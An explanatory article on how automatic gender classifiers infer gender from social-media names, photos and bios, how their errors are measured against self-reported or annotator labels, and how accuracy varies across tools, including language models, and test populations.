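# Errors in automatic gender inference from names and profile photos on social media

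## What does a gender classifier infer, and how are its mistakes counted?

In automatic gender inference, a program called a classifier assigns a person one of a fixed set of gender labels based on indirect signs, such as a name or photograph. The labels are nearly always male and female, sometimes with "unknown" for cases where the evidence is too weak. Social media companies run classifiers on their own users, and researchers run them on public profiles because most profiles do not state a gender and many research questions need one.

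### What a profile offers, and who wants the label

A profile on X, formerly Twitter, has a unique handle that begins with @ and a display name, which the user chooses and can change. Most users can also add a photo, a short biography, a location and a link. X's *About profile visibility settings* lists the biography, location, website and picture as always public, so anyone who collects profiles can use them as evidence.

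The display name is a better clue to gender than the handle. Karbasian, Purohit and colleagues (2018), in *Real-Time Inference of User Types*, looked up both in a database of first names and got much better results from the display name (they call it the screen name). The likely reason is that people often use their given name, or something close to it, as their display name, as *Interact and React* (2025) reports of programmers on the code-hosting site GitHub.

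Users rarely state their gender plainly. Fränti, Järviö and colleagues, in *Beyond names*, searched the profiles of 343,149 Twitter users for pronouns such as "she/her" and found them on 13,447, about 4%. Gendered words such as "mother" or "husband" appeared in about 6% of biographies. Keeping only the users who declare their pronouns would over-represent women. Women made 55% of the declarations and men 32%, but students who hand-labelled a sample of all the accounts marked only 35% as women.

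Advertising was an early use of gender inference. Twitter began offering advertising by gender in October 2012, and Underwood (2012) acknowledged in *Gender targeting for Promoted Products* that this was awkward because the company did not ask users their gender. Twitter inferred it from public signals, including profile names and the accounts a person followed, so that a beauty brand, for example, could show new cosmetics only to women. A panel of human testers found the predictions more than 90% accurate. Twitter left users out of gender targeting when it could not predict their gender reliably.

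X still infers its users' gender. According to its *Geo, gender, language, and age targeting*, advertisers can choose males, females or any gender, and X extends the gender that some people entered to others with similar accounts. X's *Data processing legal bases* adds that inferred gender also feeds account suggestions, recommendations and the ranking of posts in the timeline, so a wrong label can affect more than advertisements. Users can see and correct their inferred gender. *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, 2025) quotes the notice beside it, which attributes the label to "your profile and activity". Reaching that notice on the desktop site took five steps and a password. In the paper's survey of X users, the label was wrong more often for women than for men. X does not publish its code, so nobody outside the company knows how much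 a name or a photo affects the label.

A classifier can infer gender from a person's online activity instead of their name. Google's *About demographic targeting* gives the example of a woman who visits gardening sites with mostly female readers, so Google may add her browser to the "female" category. Google's labels are female, male and unknown.

Researchers have other reasons. Cesare, Grant and colleagues (2017), in *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?*, reviewed 91 studies and gave two. Public health researchers want to compare the sexes, and anyone who draws conclusions from social media wants to reweight a sample in which one sex is over-represented. Karbasian and colleagues had a campaign in mind, the hashtag #ILookLikeAnEngineer, which women engineers used in 2015 to answer doubts that they looked the part. Organisers of such a campaign want to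 know while it is running whether they are reaching women, men or mainly companies. (The classifier put the 13,270 accounts at 48% women, 17% men and 35% organisations.)

Fairness auditors also need gender labels. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues tested whether LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters ranks men and women differently. They had no access to members' own answers about gender, so they inferred it from first names. LinkedIn also inferred its members' gender from first names for the report *Language Matters*, which covered only men and women.

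### Self-reported, perceived and assigned gender

Names and photos are only indirect evidence of gender, which is what these users want to know. Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness through Feedback*, distinguish sex, which is biological or assigned at birth, from gender, which is how people identify themselves, and gender expression, which is how they present themselves through hair, clothes, make-up and behaviour. A photo shows gender expression, and a given name usually reflects the sex recorded at birth. Neither is conclusive, but both are consistent with gender for most people, which is why the programs work as well as they do.

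A gender classifier guesses a person's gender, and a tester marks the guess right or wrong by comparing it with a reference label. This label can be self-reported gender, which the person states when asked, or perceived gender, which onlookers such as paid annotators attribute to the person. The choice of label can change whether a guess counts as a mistake. If annotators take a woman with short hair for a man and the program outputs "male", the output is correct against perceived gender, but the program has misgendered her because its label differs from the gender she reports.

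The right reference depends on the research question. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) deliberately targets perceived gender because it studies bias among people who see only a name and a country. That seems reasonable, because a reader who mistakes a woman for a man will treat her as a man. *Gender and the Production of Research Impact* (2026), a study of academics, cautions that its labels classify names and do not record anyone's identity.

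Many accuracy figures measure how often a classifier agrees with people who looked at the profiles. Karbasian and colleagues had three team members label 1,434 profiles as female, male or organisation, and scored the classifier against those labels. Two of the LinkedIn auditors did much the same, using full names and profile pictures. If a person and a classifier make the same mistake about a photo, this kind of test counts the classifier's answer as correct.

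Self-report is the better reference for identity, though it has some noise. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026) compared what 1,047 participants reported in an experiment with what Prolific, the service that recruited them, had on file. The two differed for 34 people, or 3.25%. Most of the disagreement came from the options on the form, since 24 of the 34 had picked something other than male or female in the experiment, while Prolific had recorded their sex as one or the other. The other ten had given opposite answers. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023), a review of research on search and recommendation systems, also notes that a form with only two options can misgender people before any program has run.

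Most of the programs also use only two categories. *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* (2025) used Genderize.io, which guesses gender from a first name, and notes that it returns only male or female. Fränti and colleagues considered three methods that do allow a non-binary label, namely pronouns, keywords and human annotators, and found that none covered enough users to work at scale. Newer models could give other answers, but researchers do not always allow this. The prompt in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) gave a model an X user's handle and display name and accepted male, female or unknown. These options leave out non-binary people, and *Interact and React* found 566 GitHub users who declared a non-binary gender in their biographies, more than the number who declared there that they were women.

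### The confusion matrix

Take an invented test on 100 users, 90 men and 10 women, with self-reported gender as the reference label. A confusion matrix sets the true label of each user against the label the program assigned:

| Self-reported gender | Program outputs male | Program outputs female | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 89 | 1 | 90 |
| Woman | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all users whose label is right, which here is (89 + 6) / 100, or 95%. That is only five percentage points better than a program that labelled everybody male, which would score 90%.

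The other measures cover one group at a time. For women, the six women the program labelled correctly are true positives (TP), the four it labelled male are false negatives (FN), and the one man it labelled female is a false positive (FP). For men, those same four women are false positives and that same man is a false negative.

| Measure | Formula | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 6/10 = 60% | 89/90 = 98.9% |
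| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 6/7 = 85.7% | 89/93 = 95.7% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 12/17 = 70.6% | 178/183 = 97.3% |

Recall is the share of a group's members whom the program puts in that group, and it is the figure that matters most to those members. A woman in this test has a 40% chance of a wrong label and a man about a 1% chance, even though overall accuracy is 95%. The women's errors barely lower the overall accuracy because there are only ten women. Cesare and colleagues warn that when groups differ in size, accuracy mostly reflects performance on the larger one. Yet of the 71 studies of gender prediction in their review, 53 reported accuracy, and nine gave no performance figure.

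Precision is the share of people assigned to a group who belong to it, and it matters most to whoever uses the labels. For example, an advertiser who pays to reach the seven users labelled female reaches six women.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to the formula in the table. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two inputs than an ordinary average is, so a program with good precision but poor recall cannot have a high F1. The formula has no term for correct decisions about the other group, so the 89 men whom the program labelled correctly do not count towards the women's F1.

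A classifier can have similar recall for women and men but different precision. *Demographic Representation and Collective Storytelling in the Me Too Twitter Hashtag Activism* (2020) used a neural network to infer gender from the characters in Twitter users' names, and checked the results against the gender that users had stated in a survey. Recall was almost equal, with 83.2% of women and 83.5% of men labelled correctly. Precision was 90.9% for women and 71.4% for men, which means that more than a quarter of the people labelled male were women. These figures give an F1 of about 87% for women and 77% for men, a gap partly due to how many of each sex were in the test.

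Including non-binary users would add a third row to the matrix, and a classifier with only two labels would get everyone in that row wrong. If two of the hundred users were non-binary, accuracy could still reach 98%, but recall for non-binary users would be zero.

### Users without a label

Most programs also leave some people unclassified, and the share varies widely with the data. Behzad and colleagues left 2.3% of LinkedIn candidates unclassified, and *Gender and the Production of Research Impact* left 7.46% of named authorships unclassified. On Twitter, where a display name may not be a person's name, Fränti and colleagues could label only about 45% of users from lists of first names.

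Leaving users unlabeled when the classifier's confidence is low usually raises accuracy but lowers coverage, the share of users who get a label. Fränti and colleagues tried this with M3, a machine-learning tool for Twitter profiles, which they ran without photos. When they raised the confidence required for a label from 50% to 95%, accuracy rose from 65% to 79% and coverage fell from 63% to 28%.

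Withholding labels may affect men and women unequally. Suppose the program in the invented test now withholds a label from ten users: six men and one woman it had classified correctly, and three women it had misclassified. It labels 90 people and gets 88 right, which raises its accuracy on labelled users to 97.8%. But the number of women with a correct label falls from six to five out of ten. A tester who ignores the unclassified cases will report a recall for women of 5/6, or 83%, while one who counts them as misses will report 50%. Readers need to know which convention a study followed to compare its figure with another study's. Women's share of the data that the researcher goes on to analyse also falls, from 10% to under 7%.

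The image network built by Karbasian and colleagues labelled women with short hair as male. Every version of their classifier also had a lower F1 for men than for women (77.25% against 83.13% in the best version for the engineering campaign), but a plain lookup of names did not.

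## How does a program get from a name or a photo to a gender label?

Karbasian and colleagues used both a name lookup and an image network. Other programs read patterns in the letters of a name, or combine the name, photo and bio in one model. All of these programs calculate a number, such as the probability that a user is a woman, and compare it with a threshold to choose a label.

This section uses one invented user, Leslie Hart, to illustrate each design. Leslie is a man who makes furniture. His display name on X is "Leslie Hart", his handle is @lhart_joinery and his bio reads "Tables and chairs. Dad of two." In his profile photo he stands in his workshop behind his young daughter, whose face looks larger than his.

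### Looking up the name

A lookup program starts by searching the display name for a given name. Mueller and Stumme (2016), in *Gender Inference using Statistical Name Characteristics in Twitter*, replaced accented letters with plain ones, deleted everything except letters and spaces, and split the rest at the spaces. Their program then checked the pieces against a name list from left to right and stopped at the first match. In "Leslie Hart" the first match is the given name, but this is not always so. In the US census list they used, about 86% of people with the first name Kim are women. If a Korean man named Kim writes his family name first, the program stops there and applies that 86% figure to him.

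Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, use the name Leslie to explain the next step. If 77% of the Leslies in the reference list are women, the program gives each new Leslie a 77% probability of being a woman. Many researchers then keep only the more likely label, so every Leslie is labelled "female". This is wrong for the 23 in every 100 who are men or non-binary, including Leslie Hart. No program can do better with the name alone, because the list has no information that distinguishes him from the women. A researcher who needs only totals can keep the probabilities, since 100 Leslies at 0.77 each add up to 77 women.

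A stricter threshold would leave a man named Leslie without a label. Mueller and Stumme used a gender score, s = (M − F) / (M + F), where M and F are the numbers of men and women with the name. The score runs from −1 for a name that only women have to +1 for a name that only men have. Leslie, with 23 men for every 77 women, scores (23 − 77) / 100 = −0.54. Their program accepted a name's label only if the score was beyond 0.85 in either direction, which takes a majority of at least 92.5%. For other users, it used their posts and activity. Only 2,962 of the 6,942 Twitter users in their test had a name that met this standard, and the labels were right for 91% of them.

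The 77% also describes the people on the list, who are almost never the people under study. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of the American Sociological Association, where women make up 56% of all members but 83% of the section on sex and gender. Inference from a list of the whole association would probably undercount women in that section. A difference like this can also change which label is right for most people with a given name. If half the people on the list are women, and Leslie Hart belongs to a woodworking forum where only 10% are, the forum's Leslies may be mostly men. Assuming women and men on the forum have the name at the same rates as on the list, the ratio of female to male Leslies there is 77 × 0.1 to 23 × 0.9, or 7.7 to 20.7. The program labels all of the forum's Leslies female, although only 27% of them are women.

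Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy, so many lookup services let the researcher specify a country and then count only people from that country. This helps if the country is right for the name. If the program takes the country from the user's location, it will mislabel an Italian man named Andrea who lives in Chicago.

A country setting also shrinks the list of names a tool can label. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, ran 10,000 Chinese given names, spelled in Latin letters, through Genderize.io with and without the setting for China. They had deliberately included many ambiguous names. With the setting, the share of labels that matched the name's majority gender rose from 70.4% to 73.7%, but the share of names that got any label fell from 79.3% to 50.0%. The number of names labeled with their majority gender therefore fell from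 about 5,600 to about 3,700.

Different lists can also disagree about a name. Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore, in *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification*, combined 36 public sources covering more than 500,000 names, and gave more weight to sources that usually agree with the consensus. Suppose a source that agrees with it 95% of the time lists a name as male, while two sources that agree 60% of the time list it as female. The probability that the consensus is female is

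(0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.018 / 0.170,

or about 11%, although the female side has two votes out of three. The program then recalculates how reliable each source is, updates the names, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

Van Buskirk and colleagues call a name informative if at least 90% of its bearers have the same gender. They sort the other names by whether knowing the country or the decade would make the gender clear. Jan, for example, can look female in American data but is a man's name in the world as a whole. More data of the same kind will not help with names that are weakly gendered everywhere.

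Longer lists do not solve the problem of missing names. Mueller and Stumme found no usable match in the census list for 4,790 of 9,060 Twitter users. A second list, more than eight times as long, still left 4,323 without a usable match. Many of the unmatched entries were nicknames ("Big Daddy C"), names run together ("AlanLeong") or phrases that aren't names ("Married To Bieber").

### Reading letter patterns

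Suppose Leslie Hart changes his display name to "Lesliie", which is not on the list. A program can look for the nearest spelling instead. *Agentic Username Suggestion and Multimodal Gender Detection in Online Platforms* (Bijary, Ebadpour and Tajbakhsh, 2025) does this for Persian names, which people spell in many ways in Latin letters. Its program counts the single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into another, then divides by the length of the longer name. "Lesliie" is one deletion from "Leslie", so the distance is 1/7. The program finds an odd number of nearest names and uses their genders to estimate the probability of each gender. This method can fail when one letter changes a name's gender, as with Daniel and Daniela, which are also 1/7 apart.

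A letter-pattern model learns from a list of names labeled by gender, then predicts gender from spelling without looking names up. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, trained such models at Yahoo on 21 million distinct first names from more than 100 million users. Spelling is a strong clue to gender. In American birth records, 34.7% of women and girls have a first name that ends in "a", against 1% of men and boys. Longer patterns can catch exceptions such as Joshua, since names ending in "ua" are 98% male.

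The simplest model breaks each name into all its sequences of one to seven characters. Logistic regression gives each sequence a weight toward male or female, then converts the sum of the weights into a probability. The model can score an unusual spelling such as "Lesliie" because it has weights for many of the sequences in it. Marks at the start and end of each name distinguish the "ia" that ends "Julia" from the "ia" inside "Brian". This model performed about as well as far more complex neural networks.

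Some of the errors come from the training labels. Hu and colleagues labelled each name with its majority gender, so a name like Avery, which American parents gave to 8,053 girls and 2,098 boys in 2018, counts as female. They also tried using the proportion of girls and boys instead, but found no improvement. The worst mistakes were mostly on common unisex names such as Robin, though the model also labelled Negar, a Persian women's name, as male.

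Overall, the model was less accurate for rare names. It was right for about 80% of users whose name had fewer than 40 bearers, compared with 88% of all users. Hu and colleagues recommend a lookup for any name with at least 40 bearers and the model for the rest, so "Leslie" would go to the lookup and "Lesliie" to the model. The threshold of 40 is a compromise, because the sample needed depends on how skewed a name is. If 70% of a name's bearers in the world are women, a sample of 16 bearers has a female majority at least 95% of the time, but a name that is 60% female needs a sample of 66 to be as reliable.

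A surname can help a program classify people with names like Andrea, whose usual gender varies by country, because it can suggest the person's country. Hu and colleagues tested this on 133 famous people named Andrea, 74 of them women. A neural network that used only the first name got 65% right, and one that also used the surname got 80%. The second network still labelled Andrea Fioroni male. She is an Argentine field hockey player with an Italian surname, which suggested the wrong country.

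Mueller and Stumme built a cruder model from features such as the number of vowels and the presence of soft or hard sounds. The strongest feature was the last letter. A final vowel multiplied the odds that a name was female by 6.7, other things being equal, so the model tends to score both "Leslie" and "Lesliie" as female. It labelled 70.9% of listed names correctly, where guessing would get about half. When they applied it to the Twitter names missing from the census list, the number of users without a score fell from 4,790 to 288, and accuracy over all users rose from 63% to 69%. However, the model also gives a gender score to names that don't belong to a person, such as "Apple Support". The reference labels in the Twitter test came from three paid workers who had looked at each user's profile photo, so the labels depended on users' appearance.

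### Classifying the photo

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Gender Politics in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, classified the profile photos of people who followed or unfollowed the candidates on Twitter. Their program worked as follows:

1. Face-detection software searched the photo for faces, and the program discarded photos where it found none.
2. If there were several faces, the program kept the largest.
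3. It dropped face images below a minimum file size and shrank the rest to 28 by 28 pixels. With three colour values for each pixel, a face became 2,352 numbers.
4. A small convolutional neural network converted those numbers into a gender score. Such a network passes small filters over the image to pick up local patterns, such as edges, and combines the results in later layers.

When the scores for male and female add up to 1, choosing the higher one is the same as using a threshold of 0.5. A face that scores 0.51 for female gets the same label as one that scores 0.99, unless the researcher sets a higher threshold and leaves faces that don't reach it unclassified.

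With Leslie Hart's photo, the error occurs at the second step, before the network runs. The program keeps his daughter's face because it is the largest, then gives him whatever label the network assigns to her. If the program had kept his face, the network would still have had to work from a tiny image without most of its detail, and it could not have determined whether the face belonged to the account's owner.

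Some programs skip face detection. Bijary and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, to turn each whole profile picture into a list of numbers, and trained a classifier on 80,000 men's and 80,000 women's pictures. The program can therefore use hints outside the face and label a user whose picture is a landscape or a logo. Labels for pictures without a face rest on what men and women tend to choose as pictures, which is weaker evidence than a face. The program then combines the label from the picture with the one from the name.

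A photo classifier needs many labelled photos, and labelling them by hand is slow. Wang, Feng and colleagues used followers' first names to label their 42,554 training photos. They labelled a photo male if the account had a name like David or Michael, and female if it had a name like Emily or Maria. Any mistakes in these labels became part of the network's training data. If the list had included Leslie as a female name, at 77%, the network would have been trained on Leslie Hart's face as an example of a woman.

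Using only strongly gendered names avoids most such cases, but it does not help when a woman named Emily uses a picture of her husband, or when a user's gender differs from the one their name suggests. Scattered mistakes of this kind may do little harm, because correct examples outnumber them. Mistakes that recur among people who look alike are worse, because the network can learn to repeat them. A short list of names also excludes the faces of people with other names.

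Wang, Feng and colleagues tested the network on 1,965 photos that people had labelled by hand, and it got 90.2% right. This was a better test than using more labels from names, because the network would then have scored well for repeating the errors in those labels. Researchers should also be careful when a name lookup agrees with a photo model trained on labels from names, because the two results are not independent.

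### Combining the name and the photo

Karimi, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring Gender from Names on the Web*, combined names with photos even though they had no photos of the people they wanted to label. They first sent each name to Genderize.io. If it returned no result, they searched Google for the full name and ran Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, on the first five thumbnails. The pictures did not have to show the right person. They reasoned that people who share a full name usually share a gender, and that a surname helps identify which culture an ambiguous first name comes from.

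In a test on 1,416 academics, Genderize.io alone got 82% right, and adding the image search raised that to 92%. Recall rose from 86% to 95% for women and from 77% to 89% for men. *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations*, a 2021 study, later used the method to label 124,000 authors.

The order of the steps affects accuracy. For the 27 academics in South Korea, the image search alone was right 74% of the time, but the combined method was right only 37% of the time. The combined method used photos only when Genderize.io gave no label, so it probably did worse because Genderize.io gave wrong labels to some Korean names. A second version, which ran both methods on everyone and weighted them by their confidence, was right 66% of the time. The first version would probably mislabel Leslie Hart too, because Genderize.io would label him female and the program would never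 search for pictures of him.

*Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (Wang, Hale and colleagues, 2019) describes M3, a model built to label Twitter accounts in 32 languages as a step towards population estimates. M3 learns how to weigh an account's handle, display name, bio and photo instead of following a fixed order. It has separate outputs for gender, age group and whether the account belongs to an organisation.

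M3 uses an image network called DenseNet to process the whole photo, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, rather than cropping it to a face. This lets it label photos in which other programs find no face. M3 can also learn from the surroundings, and its developers noticed that it associated certain sports with men. Leslie Hart's workshop might therefore count towards "male", and so might the workshop of a woman who makes furniture.

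Three more networks read the handle, display name and bio one character at a time, in both directions. They are LSTMs, which carry information along a sequence. M3 attaches a code for the user's language to each character, because the same letter can mean different things in different languages. The developers first trained the image and text networks separately. They then removed the final layers, joined what remained through two layers of 2,048 units each, and trained the whole model further. During this stage they hid each of the four sources a quarter of the time, so that M3 would still work for an account with no bio or no photo.

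M3's developers took their first gender labels from phrases in users' bios, such as "mother of two wonderful kids" or "26 y/o dude". Leslie Hart's "Dad of two" is the sort of phrase that would get him labelled male. This method labelled 3.98 million accounts, mostly in English. Before training, the developers replaced the gendered word in each phrase with a blank marker so that M3 would learn from other clues. These labels are closer to self-report than an annotator's guess is, but they over-represent people who mention being a parent or a "dude" in their bios.

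To cover other languages, the developers used co-training. They ran the trained image network on a pool of 37 million unlabelled profiles and kept the gender labels it assigned with a confidence of at least 0.9. These 2.26 million labels, together with the text of the same profiles, helped train the text networks. The text networks then labelled another 8.28 million. The final training set had 14.53 million gender labels, so only about 27% came directly from users' own words.

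In M3, errors can therefore pass from photos to names, the reverse of what could happen in the election study. If the image network confidently labels a woman male, her name and bio become training examples for "male". The high threshold removes only doubtful labels, so these mistakes remain. Even so, co-training and machine-translated bios together raised M3's gender score on a test in 32 languages from 0.875 to 0.915.

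That test used 4,732 profiles labelled by paid annotators. The scores are macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each group:

| Evidence given to M3 | Gender | Age group | Person or organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo and text | 0.915 | 0.425 | 0.898 |
| Photo only | 0.837 | 0.359 | 0.892 |
| Text only | 0.862 | 0.372 | 0.822 |

Gender was much easier to predict than age, which M3 had to place in one of four groups. The photo mattered less on the mostly English profiles with labels from bios, where M3 scored 0.918 for gender with all inputs and 0.905 with text alone. One reason may be that text is less informative in languages with less training data. Another is that the annotators looked at the photos, which favours a model that also uses them.

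### Asking a vision-language model

Researchers have also given this task to general vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, so they write instructions instead of training a classifier. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, the fullest prompt included an X user's handle, display name, bio, three posts and photo. The instructions were to reason step by step, weigh the clues against each other and answer "unknown" if the evidence was too weak. The answer had to list an age group, gender, race and a confidence between 0 and 1. The study used GPT-5 for the text-only prompts and GPT-4o for the prompt with photos.

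Such a model can give "Dad of two" more weight than the name Leslie, and a larger face in the photo won't necessarily mislead it. But its confidence score is hard to use for filtering gender labels. The prompt asked for one score covering age, gender and race together, so the model might report 0.6 for Leslie Hart if his gender was clear but his age wasn't. A researcher who kept only scores above 0.8 would then lose a correct gender label. The model also writes the score as part of its answer, so a researcher has to check whether answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

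The wording of the prompt can change who gets a label. Pipal and colleagues tried several prompts on 200 Chinese names with Claude Haiku 4.5. When they asked for "Male, Female, or Unknown", it labelled 8% of the names and got 94% of those right. When they asked which gender the name was more commonly associated with, it labelled every name but got only 55% right. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from labelling 26% of names with 94% accuracy to labelling 81% with 81% accuracy. The change of wording had much the same effect as lowering a numerical threshold, although the researchers had not set one.

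Other researchers have designed their prompts to limit guessing. *Exploring the Role of Women in Hugging Face Organizations* (2025) gave the model a name and, where available, a location, and let it answer "Unknown" so that it would not get answers right by chance. *Beyond Content* (2025), which studied AI-generated pictures, asked three vision-language models whether the people in each image were male, female or neither. It kept a label only if at least two models agreed, which filters out mistakes made by a single model but not those shared by two.

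A language model that can browse the web may need only a handle or a link to infer a user's gender. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) supplied nothing else about the user, and the model looked up the account itself. Their prompts asked for a judgement from the user's posts and allowed only "Female" or "Male". But when they created test accounts with some profile elements missing, they found that the models relied on names and profile pictures. A researcher who read only the prompt would wrongly think the label came from the user's posts.

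## How accurate are current tools, and what are they checked against?

Recent tests put the accuracy of gender inference between 65% and almost 100%. Differences between the tools explain only part of that range. M3, a model that combines a profile's names, bio and photo, scored 94% in one test and 65% in another. It ran without photos in the second test, but its developers had found that removing photos lowered its score by only one to five points. The rest of the drop probably has more to do with who was in each test and which labels counted as correct.

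### GPT-5 on clear profiles

In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yang, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-5 did very well at inferring gender from real X profiles. They also wanted to predict age and race, so they searched for American users who had posted about their own birthdays. They accepted only users whose pronouns or selfies made their gender evident, and replaced anyone whose profile gave unclear or contradictory signs. Two trained annotators then labelled each profile using pronouns, first names and selfies, and a third settled disagreements. The sample had 146 men and 117 women.

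| Evidence from the profile | Model | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handle only | Jaech and Ostendorf's model (2015) | 78% |
| Handle only | GenderPerformer (2018) | 84% |
| Handle only | GPT-5 | 91% |
| Handle and display name | GPT-5 | 94% |
| Names and bio | GPT-5 | 94% |
| Names, bio and one post | GPT-5 | 95% |
| Names, bio and three posts | GPT-5 | 97% |
| Names, bio, three posts and photo | GPT-4o | 98% |
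| Names, bio and photo | M3 | 94% |
| Names, bio and photo | GPT-5, according to the paper | 98% |

Most of the accuracy came from the names. GPT-5 inferred gender correctly for 91% of these users from the handle alone, which suggests that many of them had put their first names in their handles.

The photo added at most one point, and even that is uncertain because the researchers switched models. They could not send images to GPT-5 through its API, so they used the older GPT-4o for photos. The 98% that the paper credits to GPT-5 in the comparison with M3 is therefore presumably GPT-4o's as well.

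The paper is also unclear about how many profiles the scores cover. Yang and colleagues write in one place that they labelled 120 of the 263 profiles by hand as the reference, and in another that all 263 had labels. If the scores cover all 263, M3 made about 16 mistakes and the GPT model about five, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. If they cover only 120, the counts are about seven and two, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues also don't explain how they scored the answer "unknown", which the prompt allowed. If they left those answers out, the 94% for names alone describes only the users for whom GPT-5 gave a gender.

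### Browsing models on survey participants

Alizadeh and colleagues checked models against the gender people had reported for themselves. In 2018, participants in a survey on Prolific gave their gender and Twitter handle. The survey produced 1,901 usable handles, 55% of them belonging to women. The largest groups of participants lived in Britain (43%) and the United States (18%). When the researchers rechecked the accounts for their 2025 paper, 1,384 were still online under the same handle. They gave each handle, or a link to the profile, to two OpenAI models that can browse the web, o3 and GPT-4o.

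At best, o3 labelled 79% of users correctly and GPT-4o 78%. Labelling everybody female would have scored about 55%, if women's share of the surviving accounts had not changed. The results also depended heavily on the prompt:

| Form of the prompt | o3, handle | o3, link | GPT-4o, handle | GPT-4o, link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unfinished sentence for the model to complete | 79% | 72% | 78% | 65% |
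| A question, after an instruction to act as a chatbot | 74% | 68% | 77% | 60% |
| A plain question | 59% | 60% | 76% | 73% |

All six prompts asked about the same people, yet o3 scored 20 points lower when asked a plain question than when given a sentence to finish. The 79% figure comes from the best of the six prompts, so a researcher who wrote a different one could get much worse results without knowing it.

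GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same overall accuracy, but o3 was clearly better at identifying men than women, while GPT-4o showed no notable gap. Since o3's overall accuracy was 79%, it must have correctly identified fewer than 79% of the women.

Both models scored 93% on gender in an earlier part of the study, which used 48 invented accounts. The researchers assigned each one a gender, age, social class and political leaning, and GPT-4o produced matching posts, bios and pictures. X suspended 21 of the accounts, and each model made about two mistakes on the other 27. With so few accounts, the true rate could be as low as about 76%. The score is also a poor guide to real users, because GPT-4o was judging profiles it had written to reflect a gender. One invented young woman, for example, hoped for a job that would let her wear cute heels. The paper concludes that the models did better on the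 real accounts, which is true for age but not for gender.

### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT models scored 98% against annotators and 79% against the truth, but the gap can't be attributed to the choice of benchmark alone because the two tests differed in several other ways. Yang and colleagues gave the model the contents of each profile, while Alizadeh and colleagues left it to find the account. The browsing models also had to choose female or male for everyone, so they had to guess when an account gave no clues. And the survey participants were not selected for having clear profiles.

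Noise in self-report can't explain an error rate of 21%, since *A Cracked Mirror* found mismatches for only about 3% of Prolific participants.

A model can score well against self-report when it has good evidence. PPC Land's *Your name tells GPT-4o more about you than you think* (2026) describes a study by Dimitri Staufer and Kirsten Morehouse, in which 303 EU residents typed their first and last names into a tool that showed what GPT-4o associated with them. Each person chose three characteristics to check. About a third, roughly 100 people, chose sex or gender, and they judged 94.4% of GPT-4o's answers correct, almost exactly GPT-5's score on names in the X test. The figure may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, since the tool showed no guess when confidence was very low, and 89% of the participants were white Europeans, whose names are probably common in its training data.

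Fränti and colleagues compared tools with the labels students gave about 2,800 ordinary Twitter accounts after looking at the profile and posts. Lists of first names agreed with the students on 72% of the accounts the lists could label, and M3 without photos agreed on 65%. Since the students marked only 35% of accounts as women's, a program that labelled everybody male would also have scored about 65%.

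Put side by side, the four tests look like this:

| | Checked against annotators | Checked against self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Clear profiles or full names | 94–98% (Yang and colleagues) | 94% (study described by PPC Land) |
| Ordinary profiles | 65–72% (Fränti and colleagues) | 78–79% (Alizadeh and colleagues) |

The comparison is rough because the tools differ, and the weakest ones are in the lower left cell. Still, accuracy is at least 15 points lower on ordinary profiles, whether the reference labels come from annotators or self-report. Accuracy differs less between the two kinds of label, and on ordinary profiles it is higher with self-report. The quality of the evidence in the profile therefore seems to matter more here than the choice of reference label.

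### How annotators' mistakes change the score

The choice of reference can still raise or lower the measured error. Suppose 1,000 users report their gender as male or female. A tool mislabels 80 of them, for a true error rate of 8%, and annotators mislabel 50.

Suppose a tool misclassifies 80 of 1,000 users, and the annotators it is checked against mislabel 50. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about only four users (8% of 50). The tool will disagree with the annotators about the 76 users it alone got wrong and the 46 they alone got wrong. Those 122 disagreements give the tool an apparent error rate of 12.2%, when its true rate is 8%.

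Now suppose the tool also mislabels all 50 users whom the annotators got wrong. With only two labels, the tool and the annotators agree on those users, so the test counts all 50 as correct. That leaves only 30 apparent mistakes, or 3%. The tool looks much better than it is because the count leaves out the people whom both it and the annotators misread.

Annotators are likely to make independent mistakes when they are careless or know little about the names. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* compared labels from genderComputer, a tool that infers gender from a person's name and country, with guesses by paid crowd workers. After the researchers corrected the workers' mistakes, the tool's measured recall for women rose from 59% to 83%.

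The greater worry in the test by Yang and colleagues is that the annotators and the models may make the same mistakes, because both used first names and selfies to infer gender. A high score therefore shows mainly that a model's answers match the annotators' judgments.

Labels based on pronouns avoid this problem when the model sees only names, because users state their own pronouns and the model hasn't read them. But only about 4% of Twitter users declare pronouns, so if the test users were typical, few of them had such labels. GPT-5's accuracy also stayed at 94% when it could read the bio and copy any pronouns there, which suggests the same thing. Most of the reference labels therefore probably came from names and selfies.

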